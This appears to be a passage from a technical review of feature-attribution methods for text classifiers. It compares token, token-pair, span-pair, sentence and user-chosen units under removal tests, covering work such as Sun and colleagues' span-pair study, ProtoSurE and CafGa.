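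Real transformers can do what SLALOM cannot, partly because each layer has several attention heads, each with its own weights. Suppose one head gives "not" a value of 2 and "bad" −3, and another gives "not" −3 and "bad" 2. If the layer adds the heads' outputs, each word alone scores −1. When both words are present, the first head can attend almost entirely to "not" and the second almost entirely to "bad", for a total of about 4. *Exact Fusion of Softmax Attention Heads Can Require Exponentially Many Atoms* (2026) shows that, in general, adding several heads is equivalent to taking one average over combinations of tokens, with one token from each head. In the example, the combination of "not" from the first head and "bad" from the second has a value of 4.

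Some evidence from trained models fits this account. *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (2020) traced how BERT classified a single example, "not bad.", as positive. It found that the two words interacted in an inner layer, although "not" on its own contributed negatively. The small models in *Unraveling Feature Extraction Mechanisms in Neural Networks*, including a one-head transformer, behaved more like SLALOM. For 65 phrases beginning with "not", "never" or "hardly", removing the negation always raised the score, as if the negation were just another negative word.

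### Refitting on whole phrases

Instead of merging token scores, one can refit SLALOM with phrases as its units, so that "not bad" gets its own value and importance. Its value can then be 2.94, the log-odds of the phrase when it stands alone, and word order within the phrase is no longer a problem.

Averaging still has limits after refitting. When the two units are "this movie was" and "not bad", the classifier gives them separate probabilities of 0.60 and 0.95. If SLALOM matches these, it can predict at most 0.95 for the full sentence, but the classifier gives 0.98. An average cannot represent two pieces of evidence that make the classifier more confident together than either does alone. If a unit boundary separates "not" from "bad", the reversal is lost again.

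For phrases like "not bad", refitted scores necessarily conflict with the scores of the separate words. Some methods, such as Faith-Shap, are designed to reduce such conflicts by pushing a group's score towards the sum of its members' scores. *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (2023) instead looks for their mathematical cause in the interactions between the inputs. The size of the conflict may help in deciding whether to show a phrase as one unit. There is reason to do so for "not bad", whose refitted value is at least 4.04 above any merged value consistent with the words' separate outputs. Where the two values nearly agree, merging gives almost the same phrase value without running the classifier again.

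An unreviewed school project refitted SLALOM on phrases, but it does not provide reliable evidence that refitted scores are more faithful. Leemann and colleagues' tests removed individual tokens, so they do not show how well merged or refitted scores would predict the effect of removing a whole phrase on a real classifier's output.

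## Tokens, token pairs and span pairs compared at equal token counts

Sun and colleagues (NAACL 2025) made the most direct comparison of unit types. They also build phrase scores by merging the scores of smaller units, and they give single tokens, token pairs and span pairs the same token budget. Both of their tasks require the classifier to compare two texts. In natural language inference, it decides whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. In fact-checking, it decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is inconclusive.

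### Scores for links between two texts

*Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans* (Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2023) gives the example of the premise "Two women are running" and the hypothesis "Two men are walking". "Women" is evidence of a contradiction only because the hypothesis has "men" in the same place. Separate scores for the two words can show that both matter, but not that they matter together.

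Sun and colleagues compare three types of explanation:

- Token explanations give a score to each token. The example has eight.
- Token-pair explanations give a score to each pair with one token from each text, such as "women" and "men". The example has 16.
- Span-pair explanations give a score to a pair of unbroken runs of tokens, one from each text, such as "Two women" and "Two men". Each sentence in the example contains ten runs, so there are 100 possible pairs, and a method has to choose which to score.

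*Explaining Neural Network Predictions on Sentence Pairs via Learning Word-Group Masks* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier method that also grouped words across two sentences. The method multiplies each word's vector by a learned mask value, which determines how much of the word the classifier receives. To find these values, it learns how likely each word is to belong to each of several groups and how important each group is. It keeps or masks all the words in a group together, so "women" and "men" could form one unit. However, the words in a group need not be neighbours, and the method finally converts the results into scores for single words.

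Ray Choudhury and colleagues built the SpanEx dataset to find out which phrases people link when they do these tasks. It contains 7,071 pairs of texts from SNLI, a standard dataset for natural language inference, and FEVER, a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia. Three annotators marked spans in the two texts that meant the same, contradicted each other or differed in how general they were. They marked the largest meaningful spans first, such as "are running" and "are walking", and then smaller ones inside them, such as "running" and "walking". The larger spans averaged 2.5 to 6.5 tokens, depending on the dataset and the type of link, and most of the smaller ones were single words.

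The annotators often disagreed about exactly where a phrase began and ended. For the larger spans on SNLI, all three marked the same pair in 24% of cases when the boundaries had to match exactly, and in 65% when the spans on each side had to share at least one token. A method that finds phrases automatically therefore has no single correct set of boundaries to match.

Ray Choudhury and colleagues also ran removal tests on these human-made links with six fine-tuned models. They compared the links with random span pairs and with pairs in which only one span came from the annotators. They concluded that the models rely on links like those people use, especially links on which annotators agreed. But they set the removal limit in spans and did not test single tokens, so their results are not evidence that phrases do better than tokens.

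### How Louvain turns token pairs into span pairs

To find span pairs without annotators, Ray Choudhury and colleagues use the Louvain algorithm, which Blondel and colleagues published in 2008 for finding communities in large networks. Each token becomes a point in a network, and the score of a token pair is the strength of the link between its two tokens. The algorithm looks for groups of tokens with strong links inside them and weak links between them. The standard measure of this is modularity:

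$$Q = \sum_c \left[\frac{w_c}{W} - \left(\frac{d_c}{2W}\right)^2\right].$$

Here $w_c$ is the total strength of the links inside group $c$, $W$ is the total for the whole network, and $d_c$ is the sum of the link strengths of every token in the group, which counts each link inside the group twice. The first term is the share of link strength inside the group. The second is the share we would expect if the links were random but each token kept its total link strength.

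The algorithm starts with each token in its own group. It moves tokens one at a time into whichever group raises $Q$ the most, until no move raises $Q$ further. Then it treats each group as a single point and repeats the process. The table shows invented scores for the example, with the premise in the rows and the hypothesis in the columns.

| | Two | men | are | walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
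| women | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.05 |
| are | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| running | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The first round joins each token to its counterpart in the other sentence, which gives four groups and a modularity of 0.40. The second round merges the four groups into two and raises the modularity to 0.45. Merging these two groups would lower it to 0, so the algorithm stops with two span pairs, ("Two women", "Two men") and ("are running", "are walking").

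The score of a span pair is the average of the token-pair scores inside it, which is 0.30 for the first pair and 0.25 for the second. The strongest link in the table, between "running" and "walking", is in the lower-ranked span pair because it is averaged with the weak links of "are". The method never removes a whole span to see how the classifier reacts. As with merged SLALOM scores, the span-pair scores contain no information that the token-pair scores lack.

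### One token budget for all three types

To match the token counts, Sun and colleagues let the span pairs set the budget. Their dynamic threshold for a text $x$ is

$$\theta_{x,k} = \bigl|T_{\text{span}}(x,k)\bigr|,$$

where $T_{\text{span}}(x,k)$ is the set of different tokens in the $k$ highest-scored span pairs. If the top three span pairs cover seven tokens, the test masks seven tokens for every method. For token explanations, these are the seven with the highest scores. For token pairs, the test goes down the ranking until the pairs cover seven different tokens, which could be four pairs with one token in common. If the top span pairs in the next text cover 12 tokens, the budget for that text is 12.

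The result charts use the top three span pairs, which may be a large selection for short texts. If Louvain's spans on SNLI are about as long as the larger spans that people marked (2.8 to 4.5 tokens on average), three pairs without overlaps contain 17 to 27 tokens. That is probably most of an SNLI text, and rankings matter less when the selection leaves out little of the text.

The test counts label flips and ignores changes in probability. With $g$ for the predicted class and $T$ for the selected tokens, the two scores for a text are

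$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } g(x \setminus T) \neq g(x)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } g(T) = g(x)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Sun and colleagues then average over texts. By this formula, higher sufficiency is better, but the chart captions mark lower sufficiency as better, as in the original definition by DeYoung and colleagues. If the charts plot the printed formula and Sun and colleagues read them by the captions, their sufficiency ranking is reversed. That seems unlikely, because they report that single tokens consistently beat random selection on sufficiency. If the ranking were reversed, the highest-scored tokens would preserve the label less often than random ones, even though removing them always changed it more often than removing random ones. The results below therefore follow the formula's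 direction and take Sun and colleagues' ranking as they state it.

### Tokens do best when removed, span pairs when kept

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base and BART-base separately on SNLI and FEVER, producing four classifiers with test F1 scores between 85 and 89. BART-base has six encoder layers and six decoder layers. Because Shapley values take so much computation, the researchers sampled 4,000 texts from each training, development and test set. They removed text by replacing it with mask tokens, which were already used in both models' pretraining.

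They scored tokens with three techniques and used a related technique for pairs in each case:

| Technique | Score for a token | Score for a token pair |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley | KernelSHAP estimate | Influence of each token in the presence of the other, averaged |
| Attention | Attention weight between the token and the first token of the input | Attention weights between the two tokens, averaged |
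| Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients on the token's vector | A similar calculation on the attention links between the two tokens |

Two models, two datasets and three techniques make 12 cases. Each random baseline consists of randomly chosen tokens, token pairs or span pairs, matching the type of explanation it is compared with.

| | Tokens | Token pairs | Span pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with the best comprehensiveness | 7 | 5 | 0 |
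| Comprehensiveness against random | always better | mostly worse with integrated gradients | always better |
| Cases with the best sufficiency | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Sufficiency against random | consistently better | often no better on FEVER | often no better on FEVER |

The comprehensiveness result is stronger than the sufficiency result. If all three types were equally good and the cases were independent, a given type would have a $(2/3)^{12}$, or 0.8%, chance of winning none of the 12 cases. Its chance of winning seven or more would be about 7%, so the lead of span pairs on sufficiency could more easily be luck. Both results are weaker than these figures suggest, because the cases reuse the same texts and classifiers and so are not independent. Counting wins also ignores the size of each lead.

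Single tokens were the only type to beat random selection reliably on both measures. Span pairs struggled to beat it on FEVER in sufficiency, which tests the selected text alone. Sun and colleagues suggest that FEVER's longer inputs make it harder for explanations to show what the model did. Since only six of the 12 cases use SNLI, span pairs must have had the best sufficiency at least once on FEVER. Any lead on FEVER might partly reflect an advantage that any pair of readable phrases would have, whatever its score.

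Comparing single tokens with span pairs also mixes two differences, length and scoring procedure. With attention, a token's score depends on its link to the first token of the input, while a span pair's score depends on links between the two texts. Token pairs and span pairs use the same interaction scores, so comparing them is a better test of what grouping tokens does. Token pairs had higher comprehensiveness than span pairs in at least five cases, and span pairs had higher sufficiency in at least seven. But grouping did not always lower comprehensiveness relative to chance. With integrated gradients, token pairs mostly fell below their random baseline, while the span pairs built from the same scores stayed above theirs.

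### What the extra words in a span do

Sun and colleagues explain both results by the context words in the spans. When the test removes a span, words that contribute little to the prediction count toward the number of tokens removed. When it keeps only the span, the same words make the remaining text more coherent and give the classifier more meaningful information.

The invented scores for the two sentences show how the first half of this could work. The top span pair is "Two women" and "Two men", which covers four tokens. Masking it leaves "are running" and "are walking", which still conflict, so the label may well remain "contradiction". The two best token pairs also cover four tokens: "running" and "walking", and "women" and "men". Masking those leaves only "Two" and "are" in each sentence, which removes the conflict. If the test instead keeps only the selected tokens, both selections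 preserve a contradiction. Including "Two" then does not hurt the span pair, and its text reads more naturally.

This agrees with the results of Chrysostomou and Aletras, whose contiguous rationales also tended to do worse when removed and better when kept. But the study does not establish that coherence is the cause. Keeping phrases may also help because it damages the input less. Single tokens may also do worse when kept because they can all come from one text. If the seven highest-scored tokens are all in the premise, keeping them leaves the classifier with nothing to compare, whereas a pair always includes both texts. That cannot be the whole explanation, because token pairs also include both texts but had the best sufficiency in only two cases.

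The random baselines could help separate these explanations. Comparing random span pairs with the same number of random tokens would show how much of the advantage comes from the shape of the selection, and comparing the span pairs with random token pairs would show how much of that effect comes from selecting unbroken text.

### Agreement with annotators

The same study measured how well the explanations agreed with human annotations. This concerns plausibility, but the random baselines are again informative. The table compares the tokens in each explanation with those in the links that people had marked. It reports average precision in percent, which is high when the marked tokens rank near the top, and shows the best of the three techniques for each type of explanation.

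| Classifier and dataset | Tokens | Random tokens | Span pairs | Random span pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | 77.6 | 76.3 | 78.3 | 77.0 |
| BERT, FEVER | 61.1 | 63.1 | 72.2 | 67.5 |
| BART, SNLI | 73.7 | 73.3 | 82.8 | 70.0 |
| BART, FEVER | 59.4 | 60.9 | 70.2 | 69.5 |

Span pairs matched the annotations better than tokens did in every row, by up to 11 percentage points. But on FEVER, random span pairs also beat the best token technique, so much of the advantage there must come from selecting phrases in both texts, as the annotators also did. The scores themselves added a great deal only for BART on SNLI, where the best span pairs were 12.8 points above random ones.

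Agreement was much lower when the explanation also had to link the right phrases to each other. For BERT on SNLI, the best technique for span pairs scored 57.4%, compared with 33.8% for random span pairs. Span pairs based on Shapley values scored 30.2%, below random, even though Shapley values were among the better techniques in the removal tests. Sun and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between faithfulness and agreement with people.

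They also tested whether explanations help a second model, with the same design as the classifier, to predict the classifier's output. The second model received each text together with its top-ranked tokens, token pairs or span pairs. Sun and colleagues report that span pairs helped most in 9 of 12 cases, but their tables show 10 when symbols marked the selected words within the text and 8 when the selected words came after it. The second format worked better overall for BERT, and there span pairs led in only two of six cases. The largest gain, 8.3 F1 points, came from single tokens. These results suggest that span pairs contain useful information about the prediction, but the second model might use a highlighted phrase differently from the classifier it imitates.

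### How far the results extend

Every text in the study has two parts, and the label depends on how they relate. A film review has no second part, so it has no token pairs or span pairs of this kind to score. Sun and colleagues chose SNLI and FEVER because these were the only datasets with human annotations of links between the two parts, and they leave single-text tasks to future work. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about whether "not bad" should have one score or two in a sentiment classifier.

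A later experiment suggests that the type of task matters. The 2026 thesis by Sun, the study's first author, includes 2025 work with Yuan and colleagues on G-TEx, a method that uses highlighted words to guide a model as it writes an explanation in full sentences. They tested faithfulness by inserting words into the input and checking whether the explanation mentioned those that changed the prediction. On premise and hypothesis pairs, guidance from token pairs and span pairs improved faithfulness more than guidance from single tokens, but single tokens helped most on a task that asks which of two statements makes sense. Sun attributes this to links between parts of the input mattering less in the second task. The test measures the faithfulness of the written explanations, not the highlights, so it supports the point about tasks but doesn't show which highlights are most faithful.

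The study is also limited because it tested only one way of making spans. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the Louvain algorithm may lower the comprehensiveness of span pairs. Averaging may also lower it, because it can rank a pair of spans low even when the pair contains the strongest link in the text. Zafar and colleagues found that removing whole sentences ranks them better than adding up their token scores, and the same may be true of span pairs. A researcher could measure the joint effect of two Louvain spans directly, as HEDGE does for neighbouring spans, but with the rest of the text in place. This takes only three more runs of the classifier per pair. Ranking the same span pairs by this score would show whether their low comprehensiveness comes from the spans or from the averaging.

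Sun's thesis reprints the study without changing its scientific content, but it is more cautious about removal tests. The original paper argues against human evaluation of explanations that fail a faithfulness test, because they could hide a model's flaws. The thesis describes comprehensiveness and sufficiency as specific diagnostic tests to use alongside other measures, partly because they may detect only one kind of dependence between explanation and prediction. It also reports a problem with using span pairs to guide written explanations of a model's uncertainty in later fact-checking work. Sun suggests that the spans may have left out context that people considered important.

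The comparison also covers only small models. BERT-base and BART-base each have fewer than 150 million parameters. Sun and colleagues left out larger decoder-only models, the design behind most current chatbots, because of the computation required. Two of their three techniques need access to a model's internals, which is unavailable for many commercial models.

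## Sentence-level and user-chosen units for large language model classifiers

Sun and colleagues left large decoder-only models out of their study because of the computation required. Scoring fewer, larger units requires less computation, and researchers have since tried it on models with 3 billion parameters or more. In the two most relevant studies, one method splits the text into sentences and the other lets the reader choose where to split it. Neither study systematically compares large units with tokens, so they add less to the evidence from BERT-sized models than one might expect from the size of their models.

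### Comparing each sentence with learned examples

Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2026), in *Making Sense of LLM Decisions*, introduced ProtoSurE, a surrogate model that explains a language model's labels sentence by sentence. LIME fits a new surrogate for every text. ProtoSurE instead uses one surrogate for a whole dataset, trained on texts that the language model has labeled. It needs no correct labels, because its aim is to imitate the language model, mistakes included. It works in four steps:

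1. Split the text at every full stop, exclamation mark and question mark.
2. Turn the tokens of each sentence into vectors with a separate encoder, mix them with an attention layer, and average them into one vector $h_i$ for sentence $i$.
3. Compare $h_i$ with a set of prototypes, which are learned vectors that each represent a typical kind of sentence. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.
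4. Multiply each similarity by a learned weight for each class, and add up the results.

Leaving out constant terms, the score for class $c$ is

$$F_c = \sum_i \sum_k w_{c,k}\,\cos(h_i, p_k),$$

where $p_k$ is prototype $k$ and $w_{c,k}$ is its weight for the class. The inner sum is the contribution of sentence $i$, which serves as its attribution score.

The prototypes start as the centres of clusters of training sentences and move during training. To make a prototype readable, ProtoSurE shows the training sentence closest to it. In an illustration by Wei and colleagues, "The staff were incredibly helpful." has a similarity of 0.88 to a prototype about service. That prototype has a weight of 0.80 for "positive", so the sentence adds 0.70 to the "positive" score. A sentence about a spotless room adds 0.87 and one about breakfast adds 0.45. The total is 2.02 for "positive" and 0.45 for "negative".

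The illustration shows only the strongest prototype for each sentence, but the score adds up all of them. Wei and colleagues tried between 10 and 4,000 prototypes and found that using more generally improved results on removal tests. With thousands of prototypes, however, the one example sentence shown may account for only a small part of the score.

ProtoSurE also adds up a separate contribution from each sentence, so it cannot represent joint effects between sentences. In "The critics call it a masterpiece. They are wrong.", the second sentence reverses the first. ProtoSurE would still count the first as praise, or nearly so, because it encodes each sentence separately.

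### Token scores inside the sentence scores

Although its explanations consist of sentences, ProtoSurE uses token attributions internally. Wei and colleagues first score every token with a method that combines the language model's attention weights and gradients. They rescale the scores within each sentence so that they sum to 1, and add them to the raw attention scores in step 2:

$$A_i = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_i K_i^\top}{\sqrt d} + \hat r_i\right).$$

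Here $Q_i$ and $K_i$ are transformed copies of the token vectors in sentence $i$, $d$ is the length of each vector, and $\hat r_i$ contains the rescaled token scores. Tokens that mattered to the language model therefore get more attention in the surrogate. If no token score is negative, each rescaled score lies between 0 and 1, so adding the scores can multiply one token's attention relative to another's by at most $e$, or about 2.7.

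The measured effect was also small. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the token scores raised the share of the model's labels that ProtoSurE predicted correctly from 91.1% to 91.9%, averaged over three datasets. Gains for the other models were similar. This comparison does not measure how much the token scores help on removal tests.

High agreement is easy to reach on some of these tasks. ProtoSurE matched 98.4% of Llama 3.1's labels for hotel reviews, and 96.5% after training on only 128 texts. Most hotel reviews are clearly positive or negative, so a surrogate with its own capable text encoder could predict the labels well without reflecting how Llama produced them. Removal tests check faithfulness more directly because they run the language model itself.

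### A comparison among sentence rankings

Wei and colleagues ran removal tests on film reviews (IMDB), hotel reviews, encyclopedia entries (DBPedia) and consumer complaints. The table shows their averages for three language models, Llama 3.1 (8B), Llama 3.2 (3B) and Qwen 2.5 (7B). Occlusion is leave-one-out. DeepLIFT compares the model's output with its output on a baseline input and divides the difference among the tokens. The last column shows the share of texts whose label changes when the highest-ranked sentence is removed.

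| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Flip fraction (lower is better) | Flips from the top sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoSurE | 0.192 | 0.130 | 0.700 | 16.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.138 | 0.151 | 0.722 | 13.2% |
| Occlusion | 0.130 | 0.151 | 0.741 | 12.5% |
| SHAP | 0.128 | 0.162 | 0.741 | 11.6% |
| DeepLIFT | 0.114 | 0.166 | 0.758 | 11.3% |

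ProtoSurE did best on every measure. The other four methods score tokens, but Wei and colleagues combined those scores into sentence scores before the test. The results therefore show that ProtoSurE ranks sentences better than these converted methods do, but not whether removing the top-ranked tokens would have lowered the probability further. The earlier experiments with sentence-level SHAP on BERT-sized models suggest that it might have, since far less text had to be removed when tokens were the units.

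The conversion may also have weakened ProtoSurE's competitors. Direct sentence scores beat added-up token scores by at least 4 percentage points of flip fraction in the SHAP tests by Zafar and colleagues, while ProtoSurE's lead over integrated gradients is only 2.2 points. The table omits an obvious rival, occlusion with sentences as its units, which needs only 11 runs of the language model for a ten-sentence review. It also has no random ranking, so it is unclear how much better than chance any of these methods is.

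Occlusion and SHAP compute their scores by removing text, much as the test does. ProtoSurE instead learns from the language model's labels on complete texts, so its lead cannot come from imitating the removal procedure.

ProtoSurE's lead in comprehensiveness varied widely. With Llama 3.1, ProtoSurE scored 0.141 on hotel reviews, compared with 0.088 for the next best method, but on DBPedia the scores were 0.191 and 0.188. With Llama 3.2 on film reviews, every method scored between −0.008 and 0.002, so none found sentences whose removal noticeably lowered the probability.

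Surrogate fidelity did not predict these differences. On DBPedia, ProtoSurE led by only 0.003 when it matched 91.0% of Llama 3.1's labels, but by 0.051 when it matched 70.2% of Llama 3.2's. A surrogate that disagrees with the model on about three texts in ten can apparently still rank sentences better than competing methods do. Conversely, SLALOM could predict outputs well and still rank tokens poorly.

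Wei and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on the hotel reviews. ProtoSurE had a comprehensiveness of 0.005, compared with 0.004 for SELF-EXP, a method that asks the language model to explain itself, and −0.020 for SHAP. Its flip fraction was 0.749, and the best rival's was 0.758. These margins are too small to support their conclusion that ProtoSurE's advantage extends to closed models. Sentences with higher scores also tended to matter less for this model, which further weakens the conclusion. The correlation between a sentence's score and the effect of deleting it was negative for every method, at −0.239 for ProtoSurE and −0.368 for occlusion, the lowest.

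### Figures that do not agree

Some of the paper's summary figures conflict with each other. The abstract gives no numbers, but the introduction and the discussion of the results do. The last column below shows each average recalculated from the 12 combinations of model and dataset in the results table.

| Measure | Introduction | Discussion | Average in the table | Recalculated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
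| Comprehensiveness | 19.6% higher | 0.189 | 0.192 | 0.175 |
| Flip fraction | 3.0% lower | 0.685 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Agreement with the language model | 89.6% | 89.6% | 87.4% | 89.0% |

The introduction mentions four open language models, including Mistral (7B), but the table covers only three. The figures in the discussion may include Mistral, which would explain why they differ from those in the table. It would not explain why two of the table's averages differ from the results they summarise.

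The size of the comprehensiveness gain is the most uncertain. The gain over integrated gradients is 39% using the printed average and 27% using the recalculated one, and neither matches the 19.6% in the introduction. The 3.0% reduction in flip fraction does match. The errors affect the size of ProtoSurE's lead, but it still ranks first with the lower average of 0.175.

### Learning which words to keep

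ProtoSurE trains once for a whole dataset, so its explanations share the computation. Hwang, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Explaining Black-Box Language Models*, also train once, but use single words as the units. Their network selects a small set of words from each text in one pass, and they use a graph of linguistic links to favour words that belong together. This is a compromise between selecting scattered tokens and selecting phrases, because the graph links related words without merging them into one unit. The abstract reports that the selected words are more informative and better aligned with linguistic cues than those of rival methods, but it mentions no comparison of unit sizes.

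*Policy-based Word Subset Selection for Explaining Black-Box Language Models*, an earlier 2025 paper by Hwang, Lee and Lee, describes this kind of training in more detail. Its selector gives each word a probability of staying in the text. During training, it draws a random selection of words, replaces the others with a neutral word such as "the", and runs the classifier on the result. It then adjusts the probabilities to favour selections that lead to the correct label with few words. Training requires only the classifier's outputs.

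In tests on film reviews, the selector kept 5%, 10% or 15% of the words. With 10% kept, the classifier labeled 73.3% of reviews correctly, compared with 85.9% for the full text. Accuracy was 58.9% with the best competing method and no better than chance with LIME (49.6%) and SHAP (47.4%).

This is weak evidence of greater faithfulness. The selector was trained on correct labels and the test counted correct labels, so the selector could score better by finding words that fit the correct label, even where the classifier had relied on something else. It was also trained on texts in which a neutral word replaced other words, which is how the test removes words. Replacing nine out of ten words in a review with "the" makes the input unnatural, although Hwang and colleagues argue that using an ordinary word keeps it natural. All the methods in this test selected single words, so the results don't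 show how faithful phrase-level attributions are.

### Letting the reader choose the units

Sentences can be too coarse for one part of a text and suitable for another. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) is an interactive tool that lets readers choose the units. It starts with words, sentences or paragraphs, and readers can then mark any words to make them a separate segment, as long as segments do not overlap. KernelSHAP scores the segments by removing each one whole.

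CafGa explains OpenAI models through their written answers. For every shortened text, it requests ten answers and checks each against a rule the user has set, such as whether it contains "no". The share of answers that pass serves as the probability. This estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 0.16 if the true probability is 0.50. More answers would reduce the error but slow down the explanation, and CafGa already limits the number of shortened texts to keep the wait reasonable.

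In the CafGa paper's worked example, GPT-4o-mini decides whether to recommend a restaurant to a customer. The restaurant's only dish is steak tartare, and the customer does not want raw meat. With sentences as units, the two sentences containing these facts had the highest attribution scores, and the explanation had a fidelity score of 0.77. The user then separated phrases such as "specialize in steak tartare" and "only dish", which raised the fidelity score to 0.96. This score comes from a removal test, so it is closer to faithfulness than to surrogate fidelity.

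This is the paper's only result comparing fidelity across unit sizes. It covers one text, and the user chose the phrases after seeing the sentence scores. A reader who tries several segmentations and keeps the highest-scoring one is also optimising for the test, as in Chrysostomou and Aletras's procedure.

The main user study tested how useful the explanations were. Ten participants made explanations with CafGa, and four people with machine-learning experience compared them with the output of two automatic methods, PartitionSHAP and MExGen. MExGen can divide a text into sentences, phrases and words, and refines only the highest-scoring parts. The judges found the participants' explanations most helpful in 64% of comparisons. Boyle and colleagues suggest that people cut texts at meaningful points, while automatic methods sometimes produce odd groups of words. The judges' preference is evidence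 for letting people choose units, but they could not see which words GPT-4o-mini had relied on.

### How step size changes a deletion curve

CafGa plots two curves for comparing segmentations. The deletion curve starts with the full text and removes segments from the highest score down. The insertion curve starts with no text and adds segments in the same order. Both show the distance $D$ between the current prediction and the original one, so a good ranking gives a large area under the deletion curve and a small area under the insertion curve.

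Boyle and colleagues put the percentage of words, not of segments, on the horizontal axis to avoid favouring large segments, but the area still depends on the size of the steps. A sentence-level ranking gives a point only at the end of each sentence, and something has to fill the space between the points. With straight lines, the area is

$$\text{area} = \sum_k (q_k - q_{k-1})\,\frac{D_{k-1} + D_k}{2},$$

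where $q_k$ is the share of words removed after step $k$ and $D_k$ is the change in the prediction at that point.

Suppose a review has two sentences of ten words each, and the prediction depends on a single word, "awful". Removing it lowers the probability by 0.80, and no other word matters. A word-level ranking puts "awful" first, and a sentence-level ranking puts its sentence first, so neither makes a mistake. Their areas nevertheless differ under two of three simple rules for joining the points:

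| Rule between two points | Words | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Keep the earlier value | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Use the later value | 0.80 | 0.80 |

More generally, if the first unit contains a share $s$ of the words and removing it causes the whole drop $d$, connecting the points with straight lines gives an area of $d(1 - s/2)$. A sentence that makes up the entire text can therefore score at most half the drop.

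Large steps can also raise the area. Suppose any one of the ten words in the first sentence is enough to sustain the prediction, so the probability falls by 0.80 only when the last of them is removed. Removing the words one at a time gives an area of 0.42. Removing the sentence as a unit still gives 0.60, although both procedures produce the same text halfway through. The sentence-level area is larger because the straight line between measurements represents a gradual fall in probability that did not occur.

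In the restaurant example, the paper does not state how CafGa joins the points. If it uses straight lines and the prediction changes completely at the first step, a score of 0.77 corresponds to a first unit with 46% of the words, and a score of 0.96 to one with 8%. The rise could then come entirely from separating the decisive words from the rest of longer sentences. That would be a real gain in precision, because the prediction would change after fewer words were removed, but it would not mean that the sentence scores were wrong.

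One remedy is to calculate both areas from the same points. In the two invented reviews, using only the ends of sentences gives an area of 0.60 for both words and sentences. But this hides the advantage of removing "awful" by itself, so the full word-level curve is still useful. ProtoSurE's comparison avoids the problem because every method ranks the same sentences and takes steps of the same size.

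Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that applying deletion and insertion curves to groups of words is questionable, and they see some circularity in using removals both to make an explanation and to test it. They call for more reliable measures. They also say that more segments improve fidelity but take longer to score, though they did not measure the effect on fidelity.
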